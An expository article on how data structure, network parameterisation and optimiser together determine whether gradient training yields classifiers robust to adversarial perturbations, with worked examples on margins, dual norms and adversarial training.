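# How data structure and network architecture together decide whether gradient training gives a robust classifier

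## What gradient training selects and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values called weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network labels a set of training examples. A large network often has more weights than there are training examples, so many settings of the weights label the whole training set correctly but can give different labels to any other input. The loss doesn't determine which of these settings gradient descent reaches. Researchers call a training procedure's preference for some solutions over others its *implicit bias*.

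Classifiers that fit the same data can differ greatly in how well they withstand *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an input chosen to change the classifier's answer. Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2014 that deep networks are extremely vulnerable to them. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied a simple setting where the data form well-separated clusters, and showed that trained networks can be vulnerable even though the same architecture can represent a robust classifier. They constructed by hand a two-layer ReLU network (a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise) with one hidden unit per cluster. This network labels nearly every fresh input correctly, and changing its answer takes a perturbation longer than one eighth of the length of a cluster centre. They also proved that gradient training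 of the same architecture leads to a network that is just as reliable on clean inputs but, when there are many clusters, fails under much smaller perturbations.

There are three separate questions about a learning problem: whether the data allow a robust classifier, whether gradient training selects one if they do, and how long training takes to reach it if so. In the setting of Frei and colleagues, the data allow a robust network, but training does not select one.

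### Measuring a perturbation

The size of a perturbation $\delta$ with coordinates $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d$ depends on the norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The two can differ greatly in high dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and changing each by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01 but an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.55. A claim that a classifier is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm.

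For a single input, the natural measure is its *input margin*, the distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) takes the smallest such distance over the training set:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\min_i\ \inf\{\|\Delta\| : \operatorname{sign}\Phi(\theta;x_i+\Delta)\neq y_i\},$$

where $\Phi(\theta;x)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, its sign is the predicted class, and $y_i=\pm1$ is the true label. The paper's own case is one-dimensional, with training points at $-1$ and $1$. If the classifier switches its answer at a single threshold $x^*$, the margin is the smaller of $|x^*-1|$ and $|x^*+1|$. Any correctly oriented threshold strictly between the two points fits the data perfectly. Only $x^*=0$ achieves the best margin, which is 1.

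A margin on the training set does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. Frei and colleagues note that robustness on test inputs is the more common measure and often the more important one. For data drawn from a distribution, the *robust radius* is the largest perturbation size, in a stated norm, that leaves the classifier's answers correct on nearly all inputs.

### What the data allow

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, worked out how large a radius one can hope for in the *orthonormal cluster model*. This model has $K$ equally likely clusters. An input from cluster $k$ is the cluster's centre $\mu_k$ plus Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\alpha^2/d$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. The centres have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. The first $K_1$ clusters are labelled positive and the remaining $K_2$ negative.

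The noise has a total length of about $\alpha$, but its typical size along any one fixed direction is only $\alpha/\sqrt d$. For $d=1000$ and $\alpha=0.1$, which Min and Vidal use in one experiment, the length is about 0.1 and the spread along the line between two centres is about 0.003. Frei and colleagues use nearly the same model, but their centres have length $\sqrt d$ and need only be close to perpendicular. Dividing all their lengths by $\sqrt d$ puts their results on the same scale, and the guarantee for their hand-built network becomes a radius of 1/8.

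The cluster centres are perpendicular unit vectors, so any two are $\sqrt2$ apart and their midpoint is $\sqrt2/2\approx0.707$ from each. This distance limits how robust any classifier can be. Take a point $\mu_k+\varepsilon$ from a positive cluster $k$ and a point $\mu_l+\varepsilon$ from a negative cluster $l$, with the same noise $\varepsilon$ in both. An attacker can move the first by $(\mu_l-\mu_k)/2$ and the second by the opposite step, which brings both to $(\mu_k+\mu_l)/2+\varepsilon$. The classifier assigns one label there, so it misclassifies one of the two perturbed points.

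Proposition 1 of Min and Vidal uses a counting argument to turn this into a lower bound on the error. For fixed noise, the classifier labels each of the $K_1K_2$ midpoints between positive and negative clusters. If all of some positive cluster's midpoints are labeled positive, then every negative cluster has at least one midpoint with the wrong label, and an attacker can cause errors in all of them. Otherwise, every positive cluster has a midpoint with the wrong label, and an attacker can cause errors in all of those instead. The noise has the same distribution in every cluster, so the error under attacks of radius $\sqrt2/2$ is at least $\min(K_1,K_2)/K$. With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, this bound is 40%. A classifier that always predicts the larger class has exactly this error, so no classifier can do better at this radius.

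Just below the limit things are very different. Consider the rule that finds the nearest centre and outputs that centre's label. Since all centres have the same length, the nearest one is the one with the largest inner product $\langle x,\mu_k\rangle$. At $\mu_k$ itself this inner product is 1, and the inner product with any other centre is 0. A perturbation $\delta$ reduces the lead over a rival centre $\mu_l$ by

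$$\langle\delta,\mu_l-\mu_k\rangle\le\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

so the lead of 1 survives whenever $\|\delta\|_2<\sqrt2/2$. The noise costs a little of this, on the order of $\alpha/\sqrt d$.

Proposition 2 makes this precise for the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate classifier possible on clean data. It compares the sum of $\exp(d\langle x,\mu_k\rangle/\alpha^2)$ over positive clusters with the same sum over negative ones. The largest term dominates each sum when $\alpha^2/d$ is small, which makes the Bayes classifier a nearest-centre rule up to an error of order $(\alpha^2/d)\log K$. Min and Vidal prove that it withstands every attack of radius $(\sqrt2-\nu)/2$ with probability at least

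$$1-2K\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\nu^2}{64\alpha^2}\right),$$

for any $\nu$ between $2\sqrt2\,\alpha^2\log K/d$ and $\sqrt2$. With $d=1000$, $\alpha=0.1$, $K=10$ and $\nu=0.1$, the radius is 0.657 and the failure probability is below 4 in a million. Accuracy and robustness do not compete in this model, although Min and Vidal note that for some other tasks a trade-off is unavoidable. They also show that gradient flow comes close to the same radius once a polynomial activation replaces the ReLU.

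Perpendicular clusters are a special case. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) derived a condition that any data distribution must meet for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose the inputs lie in the unit ball in $n$ dimensions, and some classifier has error at most $\delta$ under $\ell_2$ perturbations of size $\epsilon$. Then at least one class has a fraction of at least $1-\delta$ of its inputs in a set of volume at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are balanced, a similar statement holds for every class.

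If no perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ changes an input's classification, the input must lie at least $\epsilon$ from the boundary of its class's region. In high dimension, almost none of the region's volume is that far from the boundary. In an $n$-dimensional unit ball, for example, the fraction is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-n\epsilon}$. For $n=3072$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is below $10^{-130}$. Pal and colleagues extend the argument to regions of other shapes using the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a classical result on the volumes of sets.

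Concentration in a small volume is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could concentrate in the *same* small set. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. At most a share $\delta$ of each class's inputs may lie outside its own set, and at most a share $\gamma$ may lie within distance $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. If both bounds hold, there is a classifier with error at most $\delta+\gamma$ under attacks of size $\epsilon$. The perpendicular clusters fit this pattern, with a separation of $\sqrt2$ and a radius of $\sqrt2/2$.

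Pal and colleagues note that the volume $C$ in their necessary condition can be large, which weakens the condition. If 95% of the images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust, and the theorem then implies very little about how concentrated the dog images must be.

Their result helps explain why earlier theorems had made adversarial examples look unavoidable. One, for data on a sphere, gives a lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs in a class, but the bound weakens as the class's peak density rises. Pal and colleagues constructed a class that sits in a small cap of the sphere and whose density has no finite peak. The bound is vacuous for this class, and a flat cut through the sphere gives a robust classifier. This shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no general procedure for finding one, and gradient descent does not search for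 one.

### What training selects

Theorists usually study *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a continuous path $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$ down the loss $\mathcal L$. The central result also needs the network to be *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying all weights by $c>0$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$:

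$$\Phi(c\theta;x)=c^L\,\Phi(\theta;x).$$

ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside a unit) have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. A two-layer ReLU network with biases only in its hidden units also has it, with $L=2$. Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, generally break it.

For a homogeneous network, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector, because rescaling the weights by a positive factor never changes the sign of the output. The loss also depends on the vector's length, through $q_i=y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)$, the output on example $i$ with its sign chosen to be positive when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss $e^{-q}$ and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-q})$ never reach zero, so once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further. The weights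 therefore grow without bound during training, and the remaining question is which direction they grow in.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, settled this between them. Suppose that at some time the average loss over the $n$ training examples falls below $1/n$. Then the loss goes to zero, the weights go to infinity, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the *parameter-space margin problem*:

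$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

In words, the problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The threshold $1/n$ is there because any misclassified example alone contributes an exponential loss of at least 1 to the sum, so an average below $1/n$ means that there are none. (For the logistic loss with natural logarithms the corresponding threshold is $\ln2/n$; Frei and colleagues get $1/n$ for both losses by taking the logarithm to base 2.)

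A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. At such a point, $\theta$ is a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients $y_i\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)$, and only examples whose output is exactly 1 contribute. Every KKT point is optimal in a linear model but may not be in a deeper network. Lyu and Li remark that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent misses the optimum.

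At weight length $\rho$ and direction $\hat\theta$, the summed exponential loss is $\sum_i\exp(-\rho^L q_i(\hat\theta))$. For large $\rho$ the example with the smallest $q_i$ dominates the sum, so reducing the loss favours directions that raise the smallest output. Lyu and Li call this smallest output, divided by $\|\theta\|_2^L$, the *normalised margin*. They proved that a smoothed version of it never decreases once the loss has passed the threshold. They could not rule out that the direction keeps moving forever, and they gave a smooth function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which gradient flow goes round in a circle. Ji and Telgarsky closed this gap by proving that, for networks built from standard layers, the direction travels only a finite distance.

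The theorem holds for any network width, initial weights and data, provided that training reaches a small loss. If there are several KKT points, however, it does not determine which one training reaches. Frei and colleagues therefore prove their fragility result for every KKT point of their problem. There is some evidence of similar behaviour in networks the theorem does not cover. Ji and Telgarsky trained a DenseNet, an image network with skip connections and biases, and its normalised outputs stabilised as they did in a homogeneous network.

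### Margin in the weights and distance in the input

For an ordinary linear classifier $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$, the distance from an example to the boundary is $y\langle w,x\rangle/\|w\|_2$. This is also the example's normalised output, so maximising the margin maximises robustness in the $\ell_2$ norm. This argument does not carry over to networks, because the problem that training solves divides the output by the length of the weights, whereas distance to the boundary depends on how fast the output changes with the input.

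A toy model with two weights shows that the classifier training finds need not be the most robust one. Let $\Phi(\theta;x)=\theta_1x_1+10\,\theta_2x_2$, where the factor 10 is a fixed part of the architecture. The training set is the point $(1,\,0.2)$ with label $+1$ and the point $(-1,\,-0.2)$ with label $-1$. Both constraints reduce to $\theta_1+2\theta_2\ge1$, and the smallest-norm weights that satisfy this are $\theta=(0.2,\,0.4)$. The resulting classifier, $0.2x_1+4x_2$, depends almost entirely on the second coordinate, because a small weight there produces a large output. Its boundary is only 0.25 from each training point, and lowering $x_2$ from 0.2 to $-0.05$ is enough to reach it. The boundary of the most robust classifier is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two points, at a distance of 1.02 from each. The architecture can represent that classifier with weights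 of about $(0.96,\,0.02)$, but their norm is more than twice as large. Training finds the fragile classifier because it maximises the normalised margin, which is 2.24 for the fragile classifier and 1.04 for the robust one.

Lyu and Li give a general lower bound on the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary, which is the normalised margin divided by a Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast the output can change per unit of input). In the toy model that cap is 10 for weights of length 1, so the bound guarantees a distance of 0.22 for the fragile classifier and only 0.10 for the robust one, the reverse of their actual order of robustness. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that the mismatch also occurs in two-layer ReLU networks, where margin in the weights and robustness "do not align, and can even contradict each other".

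### How long training takes

The KKT theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training, which networks approach slowly. Lyu and Li proved that the weight norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$ with training time $t$, so doubling the norm of a two-layer network late in training means going from time $t$ to roughly $t^4$. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With a constant step size, the normalised margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but it reached only about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Increasing the step size as the loss fell brought it to about $1.2\times10^{-3}$ in the same time. Longer training also noticeably improved $\ell_2$ robustness on both training and test images. So on MNIST the normalised margin and $\ell_2$ robustness rose together, although the theorem does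 not guarantee this. A network trained for only a few hundred epochs may still be far from the direction that the theorem predicts.

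## Linear classifiers: one dataset, three parameterisations

The toy model with a built-in factor of 10 computed a linear function, but training it gave a different classifier than training plain linear weights would have. Many networks have this property. If every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, with no ReLU in between, the whole network computes $x\mapsto\langle\beta,x\rangle$ for some vector $\beta$, however many layers it has. The layers only affect how the weights $\theta$ combine to produce $\beta$. This rule is called the network's *parameterisation*, written $\beta=\mathcal P(\theta)$.

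Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared several such networks. Each can represent every linear classifier, so any systematic difference between the classifiers that gradient descent finds must come from the parameterisation. Linear classifiers are also convenient because one can compute their robustness exactly in any norm.

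### From small weights to a small norm of the classifier

To see which $\beta$ the parameter-space margin problem favours, fix $\beta$ and find the smallest weights that represent it:

$$\mathcal R(\beta)=\min\{\|\theta\|_2^2 : \mathcal P(\theta)=\beta\}.$$

The margin problem is then to minimise $\mathcal R(\beta)$ subject to $y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle\ge1$ for all $i$. For plain linear weights, $\theta=\beta$ and $\mathcal R(\beta)=\|\beta\|_2^2$. The solution is the ordinary $\ell_2$ maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine.

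A two-layer *diagonal network* gives each input coordinate its own pair of weights, so that $\beta_j=a_jb_j$. Since $a_j^2+b_j^2\ge2|a_jb_j|$, with equality when the two weights have equal size, the smallest weights that produce $\beta$ have squared length

$$\mathcal R(\beta)=2\sum_j|\beta_j|=2\|\beta\|_1 .$$

Splitting a weight of 1 evenly over two coordinates reduces the squared $\ell_2$ norm from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, at 1. So minimising the $\ell_2$ norm spreads weight over many useful coordinates, while minimising the $\ell_1$ norm tends to concentrate it on the most useful ones.

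In a two-layer linear convolutional network, the first layer slides a filter along the input and the second takes a weighted sum of the results. Gunasekar and colleagues used filters as wide as the input that wrap around at its ends (the much narrower filters of practical networks can change the bias). The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector of length $D$ as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each frequency:

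$$\hat\beta[k]=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{p=0}^{D-1}\beta[p]\,e^{-2\pi ipk/D}.$$

Convolving two vectors multiplies their Fourier coefficients frequency by frequency, so the convolutional network is a diagonal network in the frequency domain. Because the transform preserves length, the same calculation gives $\mathcal R(\beta)=2\|\hat\beta\|_1$, and the resulting classifier tends to use few frequencies.

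A fully connected network behaves differently. With two layers, $\beta=Wb$ for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, and $\|\beta\|_2$ is at most the product of their lengths. This gives $\mathcal R(\beta)=2\|\beta\|_2$, which has the same minimiser as $\|\beta\|_2^2$, so the extra layer makes no difference to the solution. Gunasekar and colleagues worked out the formulas for $L$ layers:

| Parameterisation | How the weights produce $\beta$ | $\mathcal R(\beta)$ |
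|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | product of matrices | $L\,\|\beta\|_2^{2/L}$ |
| Diagonal | product within each coordinate | $L\,\|\beta\|_{2/L}^{2/L}$ |
| Full-width convolutional | product within each frequency | $L\,\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}^{2/L}$ |

Here $\|z\|_p=(\sum_j|z_j|^p)^{1/p}$, which is not a true norm when $p<1$. Depth has no effect on the solution for a fully connected network with one output, but it strengthens the bias towards sparsity in the other two architectures. Suppose either one coefficient of 10 or a hundred coefficients of 0.1 would meet the margin constraint. Both options have an $\ell_1$ norm of 10, but with three layers the relevant sum is $\sum_j|\beta_j|^{2/3}$, which is about 4.6 for the single coefficient and 21.5 for the hundred.

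Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the minimiser of $\|\beta\|_2$ for fully connected networks of any depth, and the minimiser of $\|\hat\beta\|_1$ for two-layer convolutional networks. The theorems hold for almost all linearly separable datasets and almost all initial weights, with an exponential loss and suitable step sizes. They also assume that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a classifier that separates the data, and that the gradient with respect to $\beta$ converges in direction. For convolutional networks, the phases of the Fourier coefficients must also converge. For convolutional networks with $L>2$ layers, the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point, because the penalty has exponent $2/L<1$ and is not convex.

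### Each attack has a dual norm

To turn these norms into statements about robustness, one needs to know how much an attack can change a linear output. For a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm $\|\cdot\|$, the largest change in $\langle w,x\rangle$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where

$$\|w\|_*=\sup\{|\langle w,\delta\rangle| : \|\delta\|\le1\}$$

is the *dual norm*. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker, for instance, can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts most, and the changes add up to $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$.

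A correctly classified example with output $y\langle w,x\rangle$ therefore has an input margin of exactly

$$\frac{y\langle w,x\rangle}{\|w\|_*}.$$

Among linear classifiers scaled so that their smallest output on the training points is 1, the one with the smallest dual norm has the largest margin. The most robust of these against $\ell_2$ attacks on the training points therefore has the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, and the most robust against $\ell_\infty$ attacks has the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines this equivalence, which comes from the theory of robust optimisation, with results on implicit bias.

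The two-layer convolutional network corresponds to a less familiar attack, in which every Fourier coefficient of the perturbation is small. A small $\|\hat w\|_1$ protects against it because $|\langle w,\delta\rangle|\le\|\hat w\|_1\|\hat\delta\|_\infty$. Faghri and colleagues call this a Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ attack. They proved that, under the conditions of the convolutional theorem, ordinary gradient descent finds the linear classifier most robust to it, without training on adversarial examples. To break that classifier, a perturbation needs at least one Fourier coefficient larger in magnitude than the maximal radius.

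### The same two points under different attacks

The training set has two points, $v$ with label $+1$ and $-v$ with label $-1$, where $v$ has one coordinate of 1 and one hundred coordinates of 0.1. Both points give the same constraint, $\langle w,v\rangle\ge1$, but each architecture leads to a different solution.

The $\ell_2$ solution points along $v$. Its $\ell_2$ radius is $\|v\|_2=\sqrt{1+100\times0.01}\approx1.41$. Its $\ell_\infty$ radius is much smaller, because the output is $\langle v,v\rangle=2$ and the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is 11, which gives $2/11\approx0.18$. The hundred weak coordinates contribute half the output, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change the output ten times as much through them as through the strong coordinate.

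The $\ell_1$ solution uses only the first coordinate. Its radius is 1 in both norms, because an attacker has to move that coordinate from 1 to 0 and changing the others has no effect.

For the convolutional network, the largest Fourier coefficient of $v$ is the one at frequency zero, which measures the average of the coordinates. It equals $11/\sqrt{101}\approx1.09$, while every other coefficient has magnitude 0.09. The solution with the smallest $\|\hat w\|_1$ therefore puts all its weight on frequency zero, so it gives all 101 coordinates the same weight. Subtracting 0.11 from every coordinate reaches this classifier's decision boundary.

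| Classifier | Two-layer or plain architecture | $\ell_2$ radius | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights along $v$ | plain, fully connected | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| First coordinate only | diagonal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | full-width convolutional | 1.09 | 0.11 | 1.09 |

Each of the three classifiers is the best in one column. Replacing plain weights with a diagonal network multiplies the $\ell_\infty$ radius by 5.5 and reduces the $\ell_2$ radius by less than a third, which looks like a good trade-off for anyone worried about both attacks.

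The bargain disappears if the strong coordinate does. Let $v$ now consist of one hundred coordinates of 0.1 and nothing else. The classifier $w=v$ has an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, but a classifier that uses a single coordinate has one of only 0.1. Their $\ell_\infty$ radii are both 0.1. In fact *every* classifier with non-negative weights has that $\ell_\infty$ radius here, because

$$\frac{\sum_j 0.1\,w_j}{\sum_j w_j}=0.1 ,$$

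so the $\ell_1$ problem has infinitely many solutions. Sparsity brings no benefit against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on this dataset and can cost a factor of ten against $\ell_2$ attacks. The convolutional solution, which weights all coordinates equally, coincides with $w=v$. So it makes little sense to call one parameterisation more robust than another without specifying both the data and the attack.

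### What a stationary point leaves undecided

The radii above are for the exact minimisers of the three norms. Gunasekar and colleagues give the penalty for diagonal networks and a general theorem that gradient descent converges to a stationary point in the space of weights $\theta$. They warn that this point need not be stationary for the corresponding problem in $\beta$.

The vector with one strong coordinate shows how large the difference can be. At a stationary point of the two-layer diagonal problem, some multiplier $\lambda$ satisfies

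$$a_j=\lambda v_jb_j,\qquad b_j=\lambda v_ja_j$$

for every coordinate $j$. Substituting one equation into the other gives $a_j=\lambda^2v_j^2a_j$. Either both weights are zero, or $\lambda v_j=1$, which means that all coordinates in use must have the same value of $v_j$. The one-coordinate classifier with $\ell_\infty$ radius 1 meets this condition. So does any classifier that ignores the strong coordinate and puts non-negative weights on the weak ones, with a radius of 0.1.

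Gradient flow on this small dataset is simple enough to solve, and it avoids the bad stationary points from almost every start. The sum $a_j+b_j$ grows in proportion to $e^{v_jG}$, where $G$ increases without bound during training, while the difference $a_j-b_j$ shrinks at the same rate. If all weights start at $\alpha>0$, then

$$\beta_j=\alpha^2e^{2v_jG}.$$

The strong coordinate grows like $e^{2G}$ and the weak ones like $e^{0.2G}$, so the classifier becomes sparse in the limit unless $a_1+b_1=0$ at initialisation.

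How soon it becomes sparse depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, each weak coordinate has a weight of 0.00025 by the time the strong one reaches 1, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is already 0.98. With $\alpha=1$, when the loss per example has fallen to about $1.5\times10^{-10}$, the strong coordinate has a weight of 10, each weak one has 1.26, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 0.17, slightly below that of plain linear weights. Nobody would normally train a classifier that long, so the size of the initial weights matters here as much as the architecture.

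With one hundred equal coordinates, the growth rates are equal, so the initial weights determine the final direction. If every weight starts at $\alpha$, the diagonal network reaches $w=v$. If the weights start as independent Gaussian draws, $\beta_j$ ends up proportional to the initial value of $(a_j+b_j)^2$, which gives an $\ell_2$ radius of around 0.6. Neither start leads to the one-coordinate classifier, which has a radius of 0.1, although that classifier also solves the $\ell_1$ problem.

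A third layer makes the one-coordinate classifier the clear minimiser, but it doesn't remove the other stationary points. Equal weights on any $k$ of the hundred coordinates also give a stationary point, with an $\ell_2$ radius of $0.1\sqrt k$. If we know only that training reaches a stationary point, the radius could therefore be any of these values, from 0.1 to 1.

### Training on attacked examples

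So far the training examples have been clean. The usual method for improving robustness, *adversarial training*, replaces each example by the worst perturbed version of it within a chosen radius $\varepsilon$ and minimises the loss on those. For a linear classifier the worst perturbation is known exactly, and the exponential loss becomes

$$\sum_i\exp\bigl(-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr).$$

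One might expect this to make the implicit bias irrelevant, since the loss now contains the right norm explicitly. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that it does not. If the data allow a linear classifier with radius $\varepsilon$, there will usually be many of them, and the training algorithm still selects one. Gradient flow on plain weights converges to the classifier with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm among those that give every *perturbed* training example an output of at least 1. The same classifier solves

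$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1$$

for some $\lambda>0$ that grows with $\varepsilon$. The solution is a compromise between the norm of the algorithm and the norm of the attack.

For the vector $v$ with one strong and one hundred weak coordinates, $\ell_\infty$ training subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each coordinate and sets any negative result to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the weights are proportional to 0.95 and 0.05, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius rises from 0.18 to 0.24. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weights on the weak coordinates become zero and the radius rises to 1. Adversarial training at a tenth of the best achievable radius therefore makes plain weights behave like a diagonal network. This happens because all the weak coordinates are at or below 0.1, which may not be true of real data.

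### Sparse and dense data

Tsilivis and colleagues also measured how such classifiers perform on new inputs. They generated labels with a fixed linear "teacher" $w^*$ and varied the number of non-zero entries in the teacher and in the inputs. In their dense setting, both had 512 non-zero entries. In another setting, the inputs had 512 but the teacher had only 4.

They trained three models on each dataset: plain linear weights with gradient descent, plain linear weights with coordinate descent (which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step), and a diagonal network with gradient descent. The diagonal network has the form $\langle u_+^2-u_-^2,x\rangle$, with squares taken coordinate by coordinate, and has the same $\ell_1$ bias as the version with pairs of weights. To set the attack size, they first ran coordinate descent on clean data to find $\varepsilon^*$, the largest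 radius at which a linear classifier could have perfect robust accuracy on the training set. They then trained with attack radii that were fractions of $\varepsilon^*$, so such a classifier always existed.

The *generalisation gap* is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on new data. Both accuracies were measured under attack when the model was trained under attack. On fully dense data without attacks, the three models had similar gaps. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with few training examples, the gap for gradient descent on plain weights was more than 20 percentage points larger than for the other two. Coordinate descent and the diagonal network already did better on clean data with the 4-entry teacher, and adversarial training widened the difference.

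Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between norms. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower the output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Keeping $\|w\|_2$ small limits this only loosely, because in $d$ dimensions the $\ell_1$ norm can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the $\ell_2$ norm. That factor appears in their bound on the error of a robustly trained classifier. If the teacher and the inputs each have $k$ non-zero entries, the part of the bound due to the attack is of order $\varepsilon k$ for the $\ell_1$ solution and $\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ for the $\ell_2$ solution. With $k=4$ and $d=512$, that gives $4\varepsilon$ and about $45\varepsilon$, ignoring a common factor that shrinks as the training set grows.

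The experiment partly supports this explanation. Coordinate descent changes the algorithm and the diagonal network changes the architecture, but both have an $\ell_1$ bias and both reduced the gap. However, the bounds do not explain the most striking result. For dense teachers and dense inputs, they predict roughly equal performance from $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ solutions under attack, and Tsilivis and colleagues note that the $\ell_1$ methods did better in their experiments than the bounds suggested. For the diagonal network, the theorem also guarantees only a KKT point, not the $\ell_1$ minimum, although they expect that the stronger claim can be proved.

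With a dense teacher and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did not outperform gradient descent even with an attack. The theory predicts this, because the $\ell_2$ bound is smaller when the inputs are short and the teacher needs many coordinates. Where coordinate descent did have an advantage, it grew as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to $\varepsilon^*/4$, but it must vanish at $\varepsilon^*$, where the constraints leave only one direction for any algorithm to find.

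### Large steps and slow convergence

The theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues concerns infinitely small steps. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss under $\ell_\infty$ attacks converges to the same robust $\ell_2$ maximum-margin direction for any constant step size, provided a linear classifier can separate the perturbed data. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues (2020) needed steps that were exponentially small in the dimension, so the newer result brings the theory much closer to practice.

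But convergence is slow. After $t$ steps the error in the direction is at most of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point dataset in the plane on which the error shrinks at exactly this rate. At a million steps, $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ is still about 0.19.

Large steps can also make the loss go up and down. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually only falls, but Feng and Paudice showed that under attack it can keep rising at infinitely many steps. Their example is a single input with one coordinate of 2 and a huge number of tiny ones, much like the vector in the worked example above. The tiny coordinates are smaller than the attack radius $c$, so the best robust classifier gives them zero weight. But gradient descent can't settle there, because as soon as one of these weights is slightly positive, the term $c\|w\|_1$ in the loss pushes it down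 by a full step and past zero, and the next step pushes it back. Each oscillation is small, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker exploits all of them at once.

For any number of steps $T$ above $64/c$, with $c$ below 2, they construct such a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a positive constant that depends only on $c$, whatever the step size. This is a worst case over datasets. The construction uses $16T^4$ tiny coordinates, or 1.6 billion for $T=100$, and on any fixed dataset the loss still falls roughly like $1/t$. But combining plain weights, $\ell_\infty$ attacks and many weak features does create a real difficulty, since an architecture or algorithm with a built-in $\ell_1$ bias gives those features little weight from the start.

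### The optimiser as a third variable

Coordinate descent on plain weights gave the same kind of classifier as gradient descent on a diagonal network, so changing the algorithm can have the same effect as changing the architecture. Both algorithms are forms of *steepest descent*, which at each step chooses the direction that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given length. They differ in the norm used to measure that length. The $\ell_2$ norm gives gradient descent, the $\ell_1$ norm gives coordinate descent, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives *sign descent*, which changes every weight by the same amount.

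On the vector with one strong coordinate, and with weights that start at zero, the gradient is always proportional to $v$. Gradient descent therefore moves along $v$, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, and sign descent increases all 101 weights equally. Sign descent ends with the same equal weights as the convolutional network. Equal weights are a poor defence against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but the best one against $\ell_1$ attacks, where the total change over all coordinates is limited. The $\ell_1$ radius is 11 for equal weights, 2 for weights along $v$ and 1 for the one-coordinate classifier.

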